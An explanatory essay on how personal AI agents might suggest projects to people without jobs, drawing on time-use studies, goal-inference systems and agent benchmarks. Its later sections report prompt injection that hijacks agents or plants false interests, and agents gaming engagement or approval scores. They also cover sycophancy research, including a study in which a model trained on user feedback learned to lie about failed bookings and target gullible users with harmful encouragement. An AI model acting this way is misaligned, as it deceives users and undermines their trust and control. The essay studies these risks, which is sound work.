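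Young men might have played more simply because they had more time, or because games had improved. To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how each activity responds to the total amount of leisure:

β = percentage change in time spent on an activity ÷ percentage change in total leisure

For young men, β was about 2.5 for computing, 1.2 for television and films, and 0.5 for socialising. Multiplying β by an activity's share of leisure gives the share of an extra hour of leisure that would go to that activity. Socialising made up about 12% of their leisure, so it would get about 6% of an extra hour, or three minutes. The same calculation gives 19 minutes to television and films, 18 to sleep, meals and personal care, 11 to computing, and 8 to everything else, including reading, sport and hobbies. These figures are rough, and β for computing fell to 1.5 in one alternative version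 of the model.

By this method, more free time explained a 22% rise in computing, but the actual rise was 60%. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues attribute the difference to better games and other online entertainment, and estimate that these improvements also reduced young men's working hours by about 2%. Better entertainment therefore seems to have changed how young men used their free time and led them to take slightly more of it.

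Manhattan Institute's *More gaming doesn't mean less work* cites figures from an earlier draft that make jobless young men look less idle. Between 2004–7 and 2012–15, their weekly time on video games rose by 2.5 hours, but their time on education and job search rose by 4.7 hours and their total leisure fell by 4.8. Games mostly replaced other kinds of leisure. These men are the right age to compare with people in a post-labor world, but many were preparing for jobs that those people wouldn't need.

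### A thousand dollars a month

A guaranteed income removes some of the money worries. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised September 2025) reports a trial that ran in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 people to receive $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes, and the larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. Participants filled in time diaries on a phone app on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month.

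Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. The largest share of that time went to leisure, although the separate increases in social and solitary leisure were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement, and found no clear change in hobbies or volunteering. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Their well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

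Forecasters on a social-science prediction site typically expected recipients to work 1.4 hours a week less by the third year, close to the actual 1.7. But they overestimated the rise in leisure. They expected social leisure to increase by 4.7 hours and solitary leisure by 2.9, while the estimated increases were 0.8 and 0.5.

Some recipients may have started something even though the averages don't show it. *Key Findings*, from OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, reports that younger recipients worked 1.8 fewer hours a week and that the effects on their formal education were larger. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, but Vivalt and colleagues found no change in the time that recipients with children spent on childcare.

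The trial gives little evidence about life without a job, because most recipients who had jobs kept them. The payment was too small to replace a wage, and staff repeatedly reminded recipients that it would end. Recipients who expected to need work again had a reason to keep a job or stay ready for one, and their friends were still busy during the day. Smaller trials have the same limits. Vivalt and colleagues describe one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month for nine months, and one for new mothers in four cities, which paid $333 a month for six years. Neither found a significant effect on employment.

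### Family, school and other sources of projects

Jahoda may have overstated what paid work does for people. Families, schools, congregations and neighbours also give people timetables, company and things to do. On this view, much of the misery in Marienthal came from poverty and the shame of unemployment, and people with decent incomes in a post-labor world could avoid both.

Paul and colleagues' comparison of groups outside the labour force gives this view some support. If everyone needed a job to get the five latent functions, students, homemakers and retired people should all lack them. Students had almost as much of them as employed people. Homemakers scored slightly lower than employed people, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. Retired people fit Jahoda's theory much better. They had nearly as little of the latent functions as unemployed people, even though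 they were better off financially and retirement is respectable.

This may be because people need someone to expect things of them, whether or not they are paid. Students have lectures, classmates and exams. Homemakers often have children to look after. Jahoda and her colleagues saw the same pattern in Marienthal. Many women there had also lost factory jobs, but their days stayed full because they still had households to run. Many retired people have neither an employer nor young children. *Which theory is best?* describes a study of unemployed men in Brighton that also found a strong link between well-being and access to the five kinds of experience. None of these men had a job, so those who had more of the five must have found some of them elsewhere.

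Family is the best supported of the alternatives, since chores and care took up 38% of the work hours Americans lost in the recession. School also does well, but it takes up only part of most lives, and a post-labor world would need a reason for adults to keep attending. The evidence is weakest for congregations and neighbourhoods. The study of young men counted religious and civic activities as socialising, so its figures don't show them separately. In the guaranteed-income trial, volunteering and religious activity did not clearly change. Someone who already belongs to a congregation may get a great deal from it, but a little extra free time doesn't seem to make people join one.

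### Why suggestions would have more influence

When Mara's job ends, she has more free time and fewer people influencing how she spends it. An invented example shows how these two changes could increase her agent's influence. In this example, she had 25 free hours a week while she worked, and she divides the 45 hours freed from work and travel as the Australian retirees did. Chores take about 17 of those hours and sleep about 9, which leaves her with 19 more free hours, or 44 in total. If her agent's suggestions determine how she spends a tenth of her free time, they account for 2.5 hours a week before she leaves work and 4.4 afterwards. If that share rises to a fifth after she leaves, because no colleague mentions a quiz team and no manager sends her on a course, they account for 8.8 hours.

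The diaries support the increase in free hours, but the move from one in ten to one in five is a guess, because none of these studies asked people who or what had suggested their activities. The young men's diaries give some reason to expect that move, since their free time went disproportionately to entertainment that was already at home and kept improving. The French retirees mostly carried on walking and gardening, which is a reason for doubt. An agent would probably have less influence over a person with settled tastes and old friends than over a 20-year-old who has never had a job.

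An agent would also lack some of an employer's influence. The hospital paid Mara to turn up, and her colleagues noticed when she didn't. She can easily dismiss an agent's suggestion, so it might often decide what she tries but seldom whether she keeps doing it. The agent could help by finding people who would miss her if she stopped coming, such as a string group with no other cellist or a hospital radio station short of volunteers. They could also give her the company and sense of being useful that a timetable on her phone could not.

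Family ties also limit an agent's influence. If Mara's sister asks her to collect the children from school every afternoon, much of her week is arranged without the agent. Someone who lives alone and belongs to no club or congregation has no such demands on her time. She would hear few suggestions besides the agent's, and fewer people would notice if the agent made a bad one.

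## How an agent gets from a person's records to a suggested project

To suggest a project, an agent has to collect records about a person, infer her goals, find activities or groups that might suit her, rank them, and choose when and how to mention one. If she agrees, the agent may act for her. It then adds her response to the records. Early screenshots of Meta's Muse agent show it doing most of these steps for an errand. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse agent is getting closer*, Muse found a permission slip for a school trip in the user's email, filled it in and noticed that the trip needed a chaperone. It checked that the user was free, then asked whether to sign them up. The goal, the date and the next step were all in one email. For a project, an agent would have to piece these together from months of records that are mostly about other things.

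*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system built at Stanford that infers people's long-term goals from what they do on their computers. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models use long personal records to make recommendations and offer help. Neither project followed anyone who took up a suggested pursuit, so they provide evidence about individual steps in the process but not about its result.

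### Collecting records

An agent starts with whatever the person lets it read. Besides Meta's own apps, Muse can connect to Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, Spotify and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. Tempo takes screenshots while a person uses her computer. One filter deletes images that contain details such as card numbers, and another blocks content that she would not expect Tempo to use. Tempo then produces a dated log of what she did on screen.

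A log of screenshots leaves out much of a person's life. Participants in the Tempo study described relationships, health and other offline matters as central to their goals, but little of this appeared in the screenshots, and work took up too large a share of the goals Tempo inferred. One participant pointed out that their goals depended on a past the laptop had never recorded.

Recording also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the log may then reflect who someone would like to be. That could help an agent identify the person's aspirations, but it would mislead an agent that needs to know how much energy the person really has on a Tuesday evening. Some participants said they thought about the recording less as the week went on.

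### From screenshots to strivings

Tempo turns the log into goals at four levels. A language model works upwards, using the results from each level to produce the next:

- An operation is a single thing that happens on screen, such as browsing YouTube search results for classical music.
- An action is a run of operations with one purpose. Messaging a friend about football, searching for Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his Wikipedia page count as one action, although they involve three applications.
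- An activity is a recurring pattern of actions with a shared motive. Tempo grouped the lead author's classical music videos, food orders and messages about election news as a way of managing homesickness.
- A striving is a pursuit that a person keeps returning to, a term from the psychologist Robert Emmons. Tempo combined the homesickness activity with research into health monitoring for relatives, and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

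A striving is usually broader than a project. Someone who strives to stay close to her family might learn her grandmother's language or organise a yearly reunion, so an agent with a correct list of strivings would still have to find a suitable project.

Before recording starts, the user answers 12 questions about her roles, routine and pressures, and about what matters to her in areas such as work, health and personal growth. The questions, which do not ask for her goals, are meant to help the model interpret what it later observes, since the same behaviour can serve different ends. For example, a person who looks up schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a place where she no longer belongs, and more screenshots may not show which.

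For this reason Tempo lets the user edit the result. She can rewrite a striving, move an activity under a different striving, merge two entries or remove one. The lead author found that Tempo had labelled messages about research paperwork as an effort to build a professional community. When the author removed that activity, Tempo moved its actions to a research activity and merged two strivings. The software blocks any later update that would change wording the user has edited. This protects her account of herself from the model's guesses, but over several years it could also preserve a goal she has forgotten to delete. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems ask users to revisit old strivings.

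### The week-long study of Tempo

Fourteen of the 19 people recruited by word of mouth and through internal university channels provided enough data for the analysis. Tempo ran on their own MacBooks for seven days and processed a median of 1,498 screenshots per person. The participants then rated the inferred strivings in a laboratory session, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average accuracy rating was 1.25, and 80% of the strivings received a positive rating for accuracy.

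To find out which parts of Tempo mattered, the researchers also ran two reduced versions on the same screenshots (an ablation study). One left out the answers to the 12 questions. The other also left out the levels and inferred strivings directly from observations. Participants did not know which version had produced the strivings they were rating.

All three versions were about equally accurate, with positive ratings for 79% or 80% of strivings, but the self-description and the levels helped identify what people cared about. The self-description raised overall ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points. The largest gain was in whether a striving captured something that mattered to the person, where positive ratings rose from 73% to 87%. The levels raised ratings of the set as a whole by 0.72 points. When participants judged whether a set reflected what mattered to them and not just what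 they happened to do, the version with levels but no self-description averaged 0.79, compared with 0.07 for the version with neither.

The self-description also caused mistakes. Tempo sometimes gave it too much weight and stated goals confidently on little evidence. One participant had to point out that they were not moving into software engineering.

People may also have rated too generously. Several accepted strivings without checking the evidence because the strivings felt validating. Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description of personality as uniquely one's own. Participants rated only what came from their own records, so the study cannot show how many would have accepted a striving inferred from a stranger's records.

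The researchers also caution that one week of recording and a single editing session cannot show whether the strivings would stay the same over months, or whether a user's corrections improve later inferences. Participants did recognise many of the strivings as pursuits that extended beyond the week, such as getting a startup running. But they were mostly describing goals they were already pursuing, while an agent looking for a new project would need to identify goals a person has barely begun to act on.

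### Two readings of Mara's records

Suppose Mara's records show that she has finished 300 episodes of drama serials and searched once for cello hire. She may love long stories and have searched out of idle curiosity. An agent that assumed this might suggest a discussion group for serials or a screenwriting course. If instead she watches serials because her evenings have been empty since her job ended, and the search was a first step towards something she would care about more, the agent would do better to suggest the beginners' string class on Wednesday mornings, which her hours at the hospital used to rule out.

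Both readings fit the records. She might also have been searching on behalf of her sister's child.

A system that requires repeated evidence will favour the serials. Jiang and colleagues used a points system like this to build user profiles from social-media records. An explicit event, such as a like, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts as half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needs only 3. Mara's episodes would earn 150 points. Her search would earn one at most, so the cello would not enter her profile even as a short-term interest. The rule is a sensible way to keep the model from inferring preferences from stray clicks, but it may miss an aspiration that begins with a single search.

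The agent would learn more by asking Mara than by watching her for another month. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, argues that agents built on language models could learn people's preferences and values by discussing them directly, instead of only inferring them from behavior. If the agent asked Mara who the cello was for, her answer could rule out that it was for her sister's child, but she might find it harder to say how much she wanted to play.

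### Finding classes and groups

Once the agent has a list of possible goals, it needs a shortlist of things Mara could do, given where she lives, what she can spend and when she is free. An agent can search beyond what any one platform offers, which is a large part of the case for language-model recommenders in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024).

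They object that today's recommenders learn from past reactions, which requires platforms to track users closely and gives the largest platforms an advantage. Users train these systems mainly by scrolling, which makes the systems hard to steer. A language model can instead read an item and judge it against preferences the user has stated in words. The user could ask why the model recommended something and correct the stated preference behind the recommendation. Such a system would not depend on a platform's data, so a small company or even an individual could run one.

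Lazar and colleagues' argument about online information and debate also applies to clubs. A string group with six members produces too little data for a conventional recommender to learn from, but a language model can recommend the group from its notice alone.

They name four main technical obstacles. One is finding candidates without central data. An efficient search seems to require a single index of everything, and its owner could gain much of the power that platforms have now. They reply that a small model could draw up a rough list for a stronger one to refine, and that even a shared index would not need to do everything a platform does. An agent still cannot find a group that advertises only on a church noticeboard, and it may suggest a class that closed last year because the web page is still up.

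Cost is another obstacle, though Lazar and colleagues expect it to fall as hardware and models improve. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, giving GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, a person's complete history took about 417,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. Using a written summary instead reduced this to about 5,000 tokens and lowered the overall score only from 53% to 49%. But when users asked the model to find an old item they vaguely remembered, the summary lowered the score from 49% to 6%. A summary of Mara's year would almost certainly include the serials but could easily omit the one search.

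Agents still have trouble modelling a person's preferences reliably over time, which affects how well they can rank their shortlist of projects. They are also still vulnerable to prompt injection, which matters most once they can act.

### Ranking the candidates

The agent ranks the shortlisted projects using its picture of the person. The order depends on what the agent is trying to maximise, and that choice has large consequences. Even with a clear goal, current models rank poorly when they have to guess what someone will want.

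Jiang and colleagues tested this with 200 user profiles. They started from more than a million real reactions to social-media posts, which Meta had anonymised by pooling similar users. They then used GPT-5.5 to invent the rest of each person's digital records, including chats, messages and a calendar. They tested four models with different methods for reading the records, making eight combinations in all. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among those eight.

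| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a user's instruction to show more or less of a topic | 73% | 78% |
| Adapt when a preference changes or a short-term interest ends | 57% | 80% |
| Rank first the post that the user engages with next | 25% | 35% |
| Recommend posts that serve an unstated motive | 6% | 24% |
| Decide whether to warn about a likely mistake | 8% | 13% |
| Stay quiet when there is no reason to interrupt | 43% | 89% |
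| All tasks in the test | 48% | 54% |

In the main ranking task, each model ordered 16 posts, one of which the user would soon engage with. It scored 100% for ranking that post first, 63% for second, 50% for third, 43% for fourth, 39% for fifth and nothing for any lower rank. If only that post earns marks, a random order would score about 18% on average. The models did only a little better than chance.

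They did far better when the user had told them what to show. The highest score for following an instruction was more than three times the highest score for serving the unstated motives in the table, which include aspirations. The two tasks use the same scoring method but different lists of posts, so the comparison is only approximate. It still supports Lazar's case for asking people what they want.

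These results are better evidence about feeds than about projects. The main ranking task rewards a model for predicting engagement, so on Mara's records it would mostly reward suggesting another serial. GPT-5.5 also wrote much of its own test material, and language models graded many of the other tasks. Models newer than the four tested may do better.

### Choosing the moment and the wording

Once the agent has a suggestion, it has to decide whether to send it. For an errand, it can use an email to decide when. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, for example, Muse found an important message that the reporter had missed. Mara's agent has no such message to help it time a suggestion about the cello.

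Sapkota and colleagues built a prototype that uses Tempo's strivings to time its suggestions. Late one night, the lead author was browsing a service for monitoring relatives' health and safety. A version without the strivings suggested comparing products or bookmarking a page. Tempo connected the browsing to his ties with home and detected a deadline competing for the same time. It suggested reserving 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish the comparison and send his parents an update. The example shows how knowledge of a long-term goal can change a suggestion, but it comes from one author using a system he helped design, and he had already started the task.

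Judging by the scores in the table, current models are poor at deciding when to interrupt. They scored at most 13% on warning people about likely mistakes, such as asking about a train to Newark when their flight leaves from New York's JFK airport. When there was no reason to interrupt, the four GPT-5.5 combinations often did so anyway, scoring below 50%. The Claude and Gemini models scored between 79% and 89% in the same cases, partly because they tended to interrupt less overall. An agent that rarely interrupts will also suggest few projects.

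The wording can spoil a good suggestion. Jiang and colleagues count it as a failure if a model makes its knowledge of the user too explicit or mentions a private event where it does not belong. Mara might dislike a message that began with the time and date of her cello search. She might feel pushed by one that told her she had always wanted to play. A goal that the agent words for her may also feel less like her own. The message could just say that a beginners' class meets on Wednesdays, the first session is free and the teacher lends instruments. But if it didn't mention the search, Mara would have no way to tell the agent that it had misread the search.

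### Acting on the suggestion

If Mara agrees, she gives the agent access to her accounts and a spending limit. It should then book a lesson, hire a cello and free up a Wednesday morning. Current models handle this part comparatively well. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, they scored between 59% and 78% on replying to a friend's message and between 68% and 84% on adapting a post for another app. They still make mistakes, and some cost money, such as paying three months' hire for a cello that is too big for her.

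Prompt injection is the more worrying failure. An attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, perhaps on a shop's web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Lazar and colleagues say that no current system is immune and that a hijacked agent could act in its user's name with detailed knowledge of them, but they judge the threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems optimistic for an agent that can spend its user's money, which today's feeds cannot do.

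Muse asks the user to approve emails and purchases. Meta has also added a separate agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and a list that shows the user what Muse has done and plans to do. But an attacker could interfere much earlier, by changing the information an agent uses to suggest projects. Sapkota and colleagues cite research in which a spam email changed the information a system held about its user. If a shop managed to plant an interest in the violin in Mara's records, the agent might suggest violin lessons. If she then approved the hire herself, a check on the payment would find nothing wrong.

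### Updating from the response

Finally, the agent uses Mara's response to revise her record. A clear yes or no is easy to use, but silence is harder to interpret. In the social-media data behind the test profiles, 64% of events were posts that the user skipped. Jiang and colleagues note that a skip may mean the user disliked the post, was busy or was scrolling quickly. They therefore ignore single skips and count a dislike only when someone passes over many similar posts in a short time.

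The same rule could mislead an agent that suggests projects. If Mara ignores three messages about string classes, she may have no interest, or she may be afraid of looking foolish in front of other beginners. If she is afraid, the agent would be wrong to drop the idea, although it could reasonably stop sending the messages in either case.

Agents also have to notice when an interest has ended. One system that stores separate facts about a person and retrieves those that seem to apply relied on outdated preferences in 51% of the relevant cases, compared with 26% for the best system. It might bring up cruise planning or Spanish practice after the user had moved on. Jiang and colleagues also traced 1,554 preferences through the records and found that people kept returning to 77% of them. Another 13% faded, 8% were growing and about 1% were brief bursts. A growing interest and a brief burst can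 look the same at the start. The records covered only 30 days, which is too short to judge a project.

### Wishes that leave no trace

Tempo sometimes identified goals that people had never put into words. One participant reported not thinking or talking about these goals because they were "so much in the background". The goals had still affected what the participant did on the computer. A wish that has not affected behaviour at all is much harder to infer, because the records look the same whether or not the person has it.

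In an invented example, 1,000 people have viewing habits like Mara's, and 20 of them would like to play the cello. Five of those 20 have searched for cello hire, as have five of the other 980, perhaps for a child or after watching a film. Knowing that someone in this group has made that search therefore raises the chance that they would like to play from 2% to 50%.

| | Would like to play | Would not | Share who would like to play |
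|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for cello hire | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Did not search | 15 | 975 | 1.5% |

If someone has searched, the agent should probably ask her about the cello, because there is an even chance she's interested and asking is little trouble. But 15 of the 20 would-be cellists never searched. For each of them, the agent estimates a 1.5% chance that they're interested in the cello, alongside similar chances for pottery, Portuguese and hundreds of other pursuits. It can't ask about them all, and better inference from the same records would not help.

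The agent is also unlikely to discover what it missed. If it never suggests the cello, Mara cannot accept or reject it, so no error appears in the records. Tests based on past behaviour miss this kind of error too. Jiang and colleagues require the preference behind each correct answer to trace back to real engagement, so their test cannot include a wish that a person has never acted on.

People may have no record of pursuing a wish because they had no practical way to act on it, as with Mara and the Wednesday class while she still had her job. Lazar and colleagues make the related point that people choose among the options they notice and might choose differently if they had more.

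A conversation can reveal a wish that Mara can describe. Tempo's opening question about personal growth might prompt her to mention the cello. But some participants in the Tempo study could tell that an inferred goal was wrong without being able to say what the right one was. One asked the system for several alternatives to choose from. Mara's agent could likewise offer her a few trial sessions and see which she wanted to repeat. If she then took up the cello, the records would not show whether the agent had found a wish she already had or had given her a new one.

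## What the agent is scored on, and how its influence changes the score

To rank projects for Mara, an agent needs a number for how good each outcome would be, and its developer needs a similar number to train it. The developer could use engagement, Mara's approval in the moment, progress on goals she has stated, or her later endorsement of how she spent the time. Simple versions of the four scores look like this:

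- Engagement = minutes of use + a × replies + b × return visits
- Approval in the moment = thumbs up − thumbs down, given straight after each suggestion
- Stated goals = w₁ × progress on goal 1 + w₂ × progress on goal 2 + …
- Later endorsement = average rating, given at the end of a period, of how she spent each part of it

The developer would choose the weights a and b, but Mara could set each weight w by saying how much that goal matters to her.

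These scores can rank the same two evenings differently. If the agent plays Mara three episodes of a serial, it records about three hours of use, but if it books her a cello lesson, it records only the two minutes the booking took. She might give both a thumbs up, though only the lesson counts towards a stated goal of learning the cello. Nobody yet knows which evening she will endorse later.

### How an agent could game each score

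A system games a score when it raises the number without achieving what the number is supposed to measure. Engagement is the easiest score to game. An agent could raise it by spreading a simple job over several messages or ending every conversation with a question. Even without such tricks, on-screen activities score higher than others, which is also a problem with feeds.

Scoring the agent on Mara's approval rewards it for whatever pleases her when she presses the button. She doesn't yet know whether the teacher is any good, or even whether the agent really booked the lesson. So the agent can gain approval by flattering her, hiding its mistakes or suggesting only things that are pleasant from the first minute.

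Stated goals are harder to game because Mara chooses them, but somebody still has to measure progress. If progress on the cello is measured by lessons attended, the agent can book 20 short lessons with a teacher who never asks her to practise. It can also talk her into easier goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals that aren't foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. Watching tonight's episode wouldn't count, since Mara was going to do that anyway. On the paper's account, people can also lose control by becoming unable to reset their goals, or by replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. An agent could therefore score perfectly on Mara's stated goals while she lost control over what those goals were.

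Later endorsement comes closest to measuring whether a project was worth it, but the ratings take months to arrive, and the agent could still game them. It keeps the record of Mara's year, so it could show her a flattering summary just before asking for her rating. It could also ask after a successful concert rather than after a bad lesson. Most importantly, it could change what she values until she approves of whatever she did.

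### People often approve of sycophancy

Developers can collect thumbs-up ratings for free, but people tend to approve of *sycophancy*, in which an AI system says what pleases the user rather than what is accurate or useful.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

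Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger. Participants felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair things.

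Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat they were also 13% more likely to say they would return. In one experiment, some participants were told that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the reply changed their judgement just as much, so labelling an agent's advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't protect Mara.

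The word "dependence" in the title goes beyond the evidence, because participants only said after one session whether they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did. The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. The 11 models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current.

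Still, the results matter for projects, because many projects depend on other people. Suppose the leader of Mara's string group tells her that she hasn't been practising, and she complains about it to her agent. If the agent takes her side, she will probably give it a thumbs up, but she becomes less likely to apologise and go back to the group. The agent's approval score would then rise while her project was failing.

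### What happens when developers train on approval

Cheng and colleagues showed that users like sycophancy, but they didn't train a model on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with the strongest reactions, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

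They built four settings in which simulated users would reward bad behaviour:

- In the booking setting, the user asked for a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- In the advice setting, the user was unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
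- In the therapy setting, the user wanted to do something like take drugs or steal. The model learned to encourage it.
- In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme they were.

The model picked up these behaviours within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement, and gave them backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It had only a short description of each user, whereas a personal agent would have years of records from which to learn what its user responds to.

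The remedies tested helped only partly. Harmful behaviour remained in the therapy setting even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all. That would be harder to catch, because a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed, whereas one who wrongly believes she has a ticket will find out at the airport. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no difference for the model trained with 2% of users rewarding harm.

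No real users took part, and the researchers call the simulated feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are small and old by current standards. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce worse behaviour than one or two turns did. The study shows how training on approval can go wrong within a conversation, but it gives no direct evidence about an agent that plans over years.

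Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, developers build a reward model that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then they train the language model to earn high rewards. For a question in which the user has a false belief:

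Change in the share of replies that agree = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of replies that agreed with the false belief before training. Training gives each reply a weight that rises with its reward. The average weight is m₁ for replies that agree, m₀ for replies that correct the user, and Z for all replies. Suppose 40% of replies agreed at first, and the average weights are 3 for agreement and 2 for correction. Then Z is 2.4, and agreement rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × (3 − 2) ÷ 2.4 = 0.10, from 40% to 50%. If only 1% of replies had agreed at first, the same weights would add about half a percentage point.

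Agreement therefore spreads most when the model was already about as likely to agree as to disagree and raters tend to reward agreement. Stronger training can also increase sycophancy in a way you wouldn't predict from the average reward, because a few agreeable replies with very high rewards can come to outweigh many good corrections. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreeable replies often earned higher rewards, and this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the rewards of agreeable replies, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

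That would leave any sycophancy the model had before preference training, and there may be a lot of it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training: first on general text, then on example conversations, and then on preferences between replies. On a test of social sycophancy, the models scored between 41% and 53% after the general text, and between 75% and 84% after the example conversations. Preference training barely changed these scores. Across three tests and three models, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training data developers choose may be more to blame than users' preferences.

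Earlier findings on where sycophancy starts were mixed, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). One group found it in models that had learned only from general text, but the result didn't hold for OpenAI's models at the same stage. The paper also describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

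These findings are compatible. Williams and colleagues show that training on users' approval can produce sycophancy and worse, while Yang and colleagues show that models can become sycophantic even when preference training contributes little. Yang and colleagues' models also didn't get repeated rounds of reactions from users they could learn to target. So scoring Mara's agent on her approval adds a risk, but the agent can still become sycophantic if its developer drops approval from the score.

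An agent trained to resist its user's influence should still change its advice if Mara says that her shoulder hurts after practice. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives preliminary experimental evidence that reducing a user's influence on a model can make the model less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons.

### When the agent changes the person who rates it

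All of this research is about whether a score measures what a person wants. It mostly leaves out *preference change*, a shift in what a person wants, including one caused by the system that serves them. Over several years an agent could change Mara's tastes considerably, and she would then rate it by her new tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a mathematical framework for this problem. The usual framework has a state of the world (s), actions the system can take (a) and a fixed reward for each result. Actions change the world but never the reward. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ comes with its own way of rating results, R_θ, and every action can change both the world and the person:

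(s, θ) → action a → (s′, θ′)

When the agent books a lesson, for example, it changes what Mara does on Wednesday and perhaps also how she will rate the next lesson. To add up the ratings over several years, somebody has to decide which Mara's ratings count. If t is the year, 0 the start and H the end, three of the options are:

- Initial self: add up R_θ₀(t), the ratings she would give each year if she kept the preferences she started with
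- Self at the time: add up R_θₜ(t), the ratings she gives each year as she lives through it
- Final self: add up R_θ_H(t), the ratings she gives each year when she looks back from the end

The four scores for an agent roughly match these options. Engagement and approval in the moment depend on Mara's self at the time, stated goals on her initial self unless she updates them, and later endorsement on her final self.

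Carroll and colleagues find that existing methods make similar implicit choices about which self judges the outcome. A recommender trained over time on clicks uses the user's self at the time of each click. Standard RLHF is closest to using the final self, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot uses the initial self if its developer first learns what a user wants and then trains it to satisfy those wants over a long conversation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer and so fail to account for changes in the user.

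### Three years of serials or the cello

An invented example shows how much the choice of self can matter. Suppose Mara's agent can steer her towards three years of mostly watching serials or three years of learning the cello. The different Maras rate each year out of 10:

| Path | Who rates it | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serials | Initial self | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
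| Serials | Self at the time | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Serials | Final self, after serials | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Cello | Initial self | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Cello | Self at the time | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Cello | Final self, after the cello | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The cello wins by 18 to 12 if her initial self rates both paths. If her self at the time rates them, serials win by 23 to 16. If the final self that each path leads to rates that path, the cello wins by 27 to 24.

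Scoring by **the self at the time** penalises anything with a hard start. In Mara's first year, which she spends on scales, the cello scores four points lower than serials, and it has not caught up by the end of year three. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If she went on to give the cello 9 a year and serials 8, the cello would draw level after ten years. Her ratings are still useful, since an agent ought to notice if she is miserable in year two. But a score that adds them up also rewards the agent for making her easier to please.

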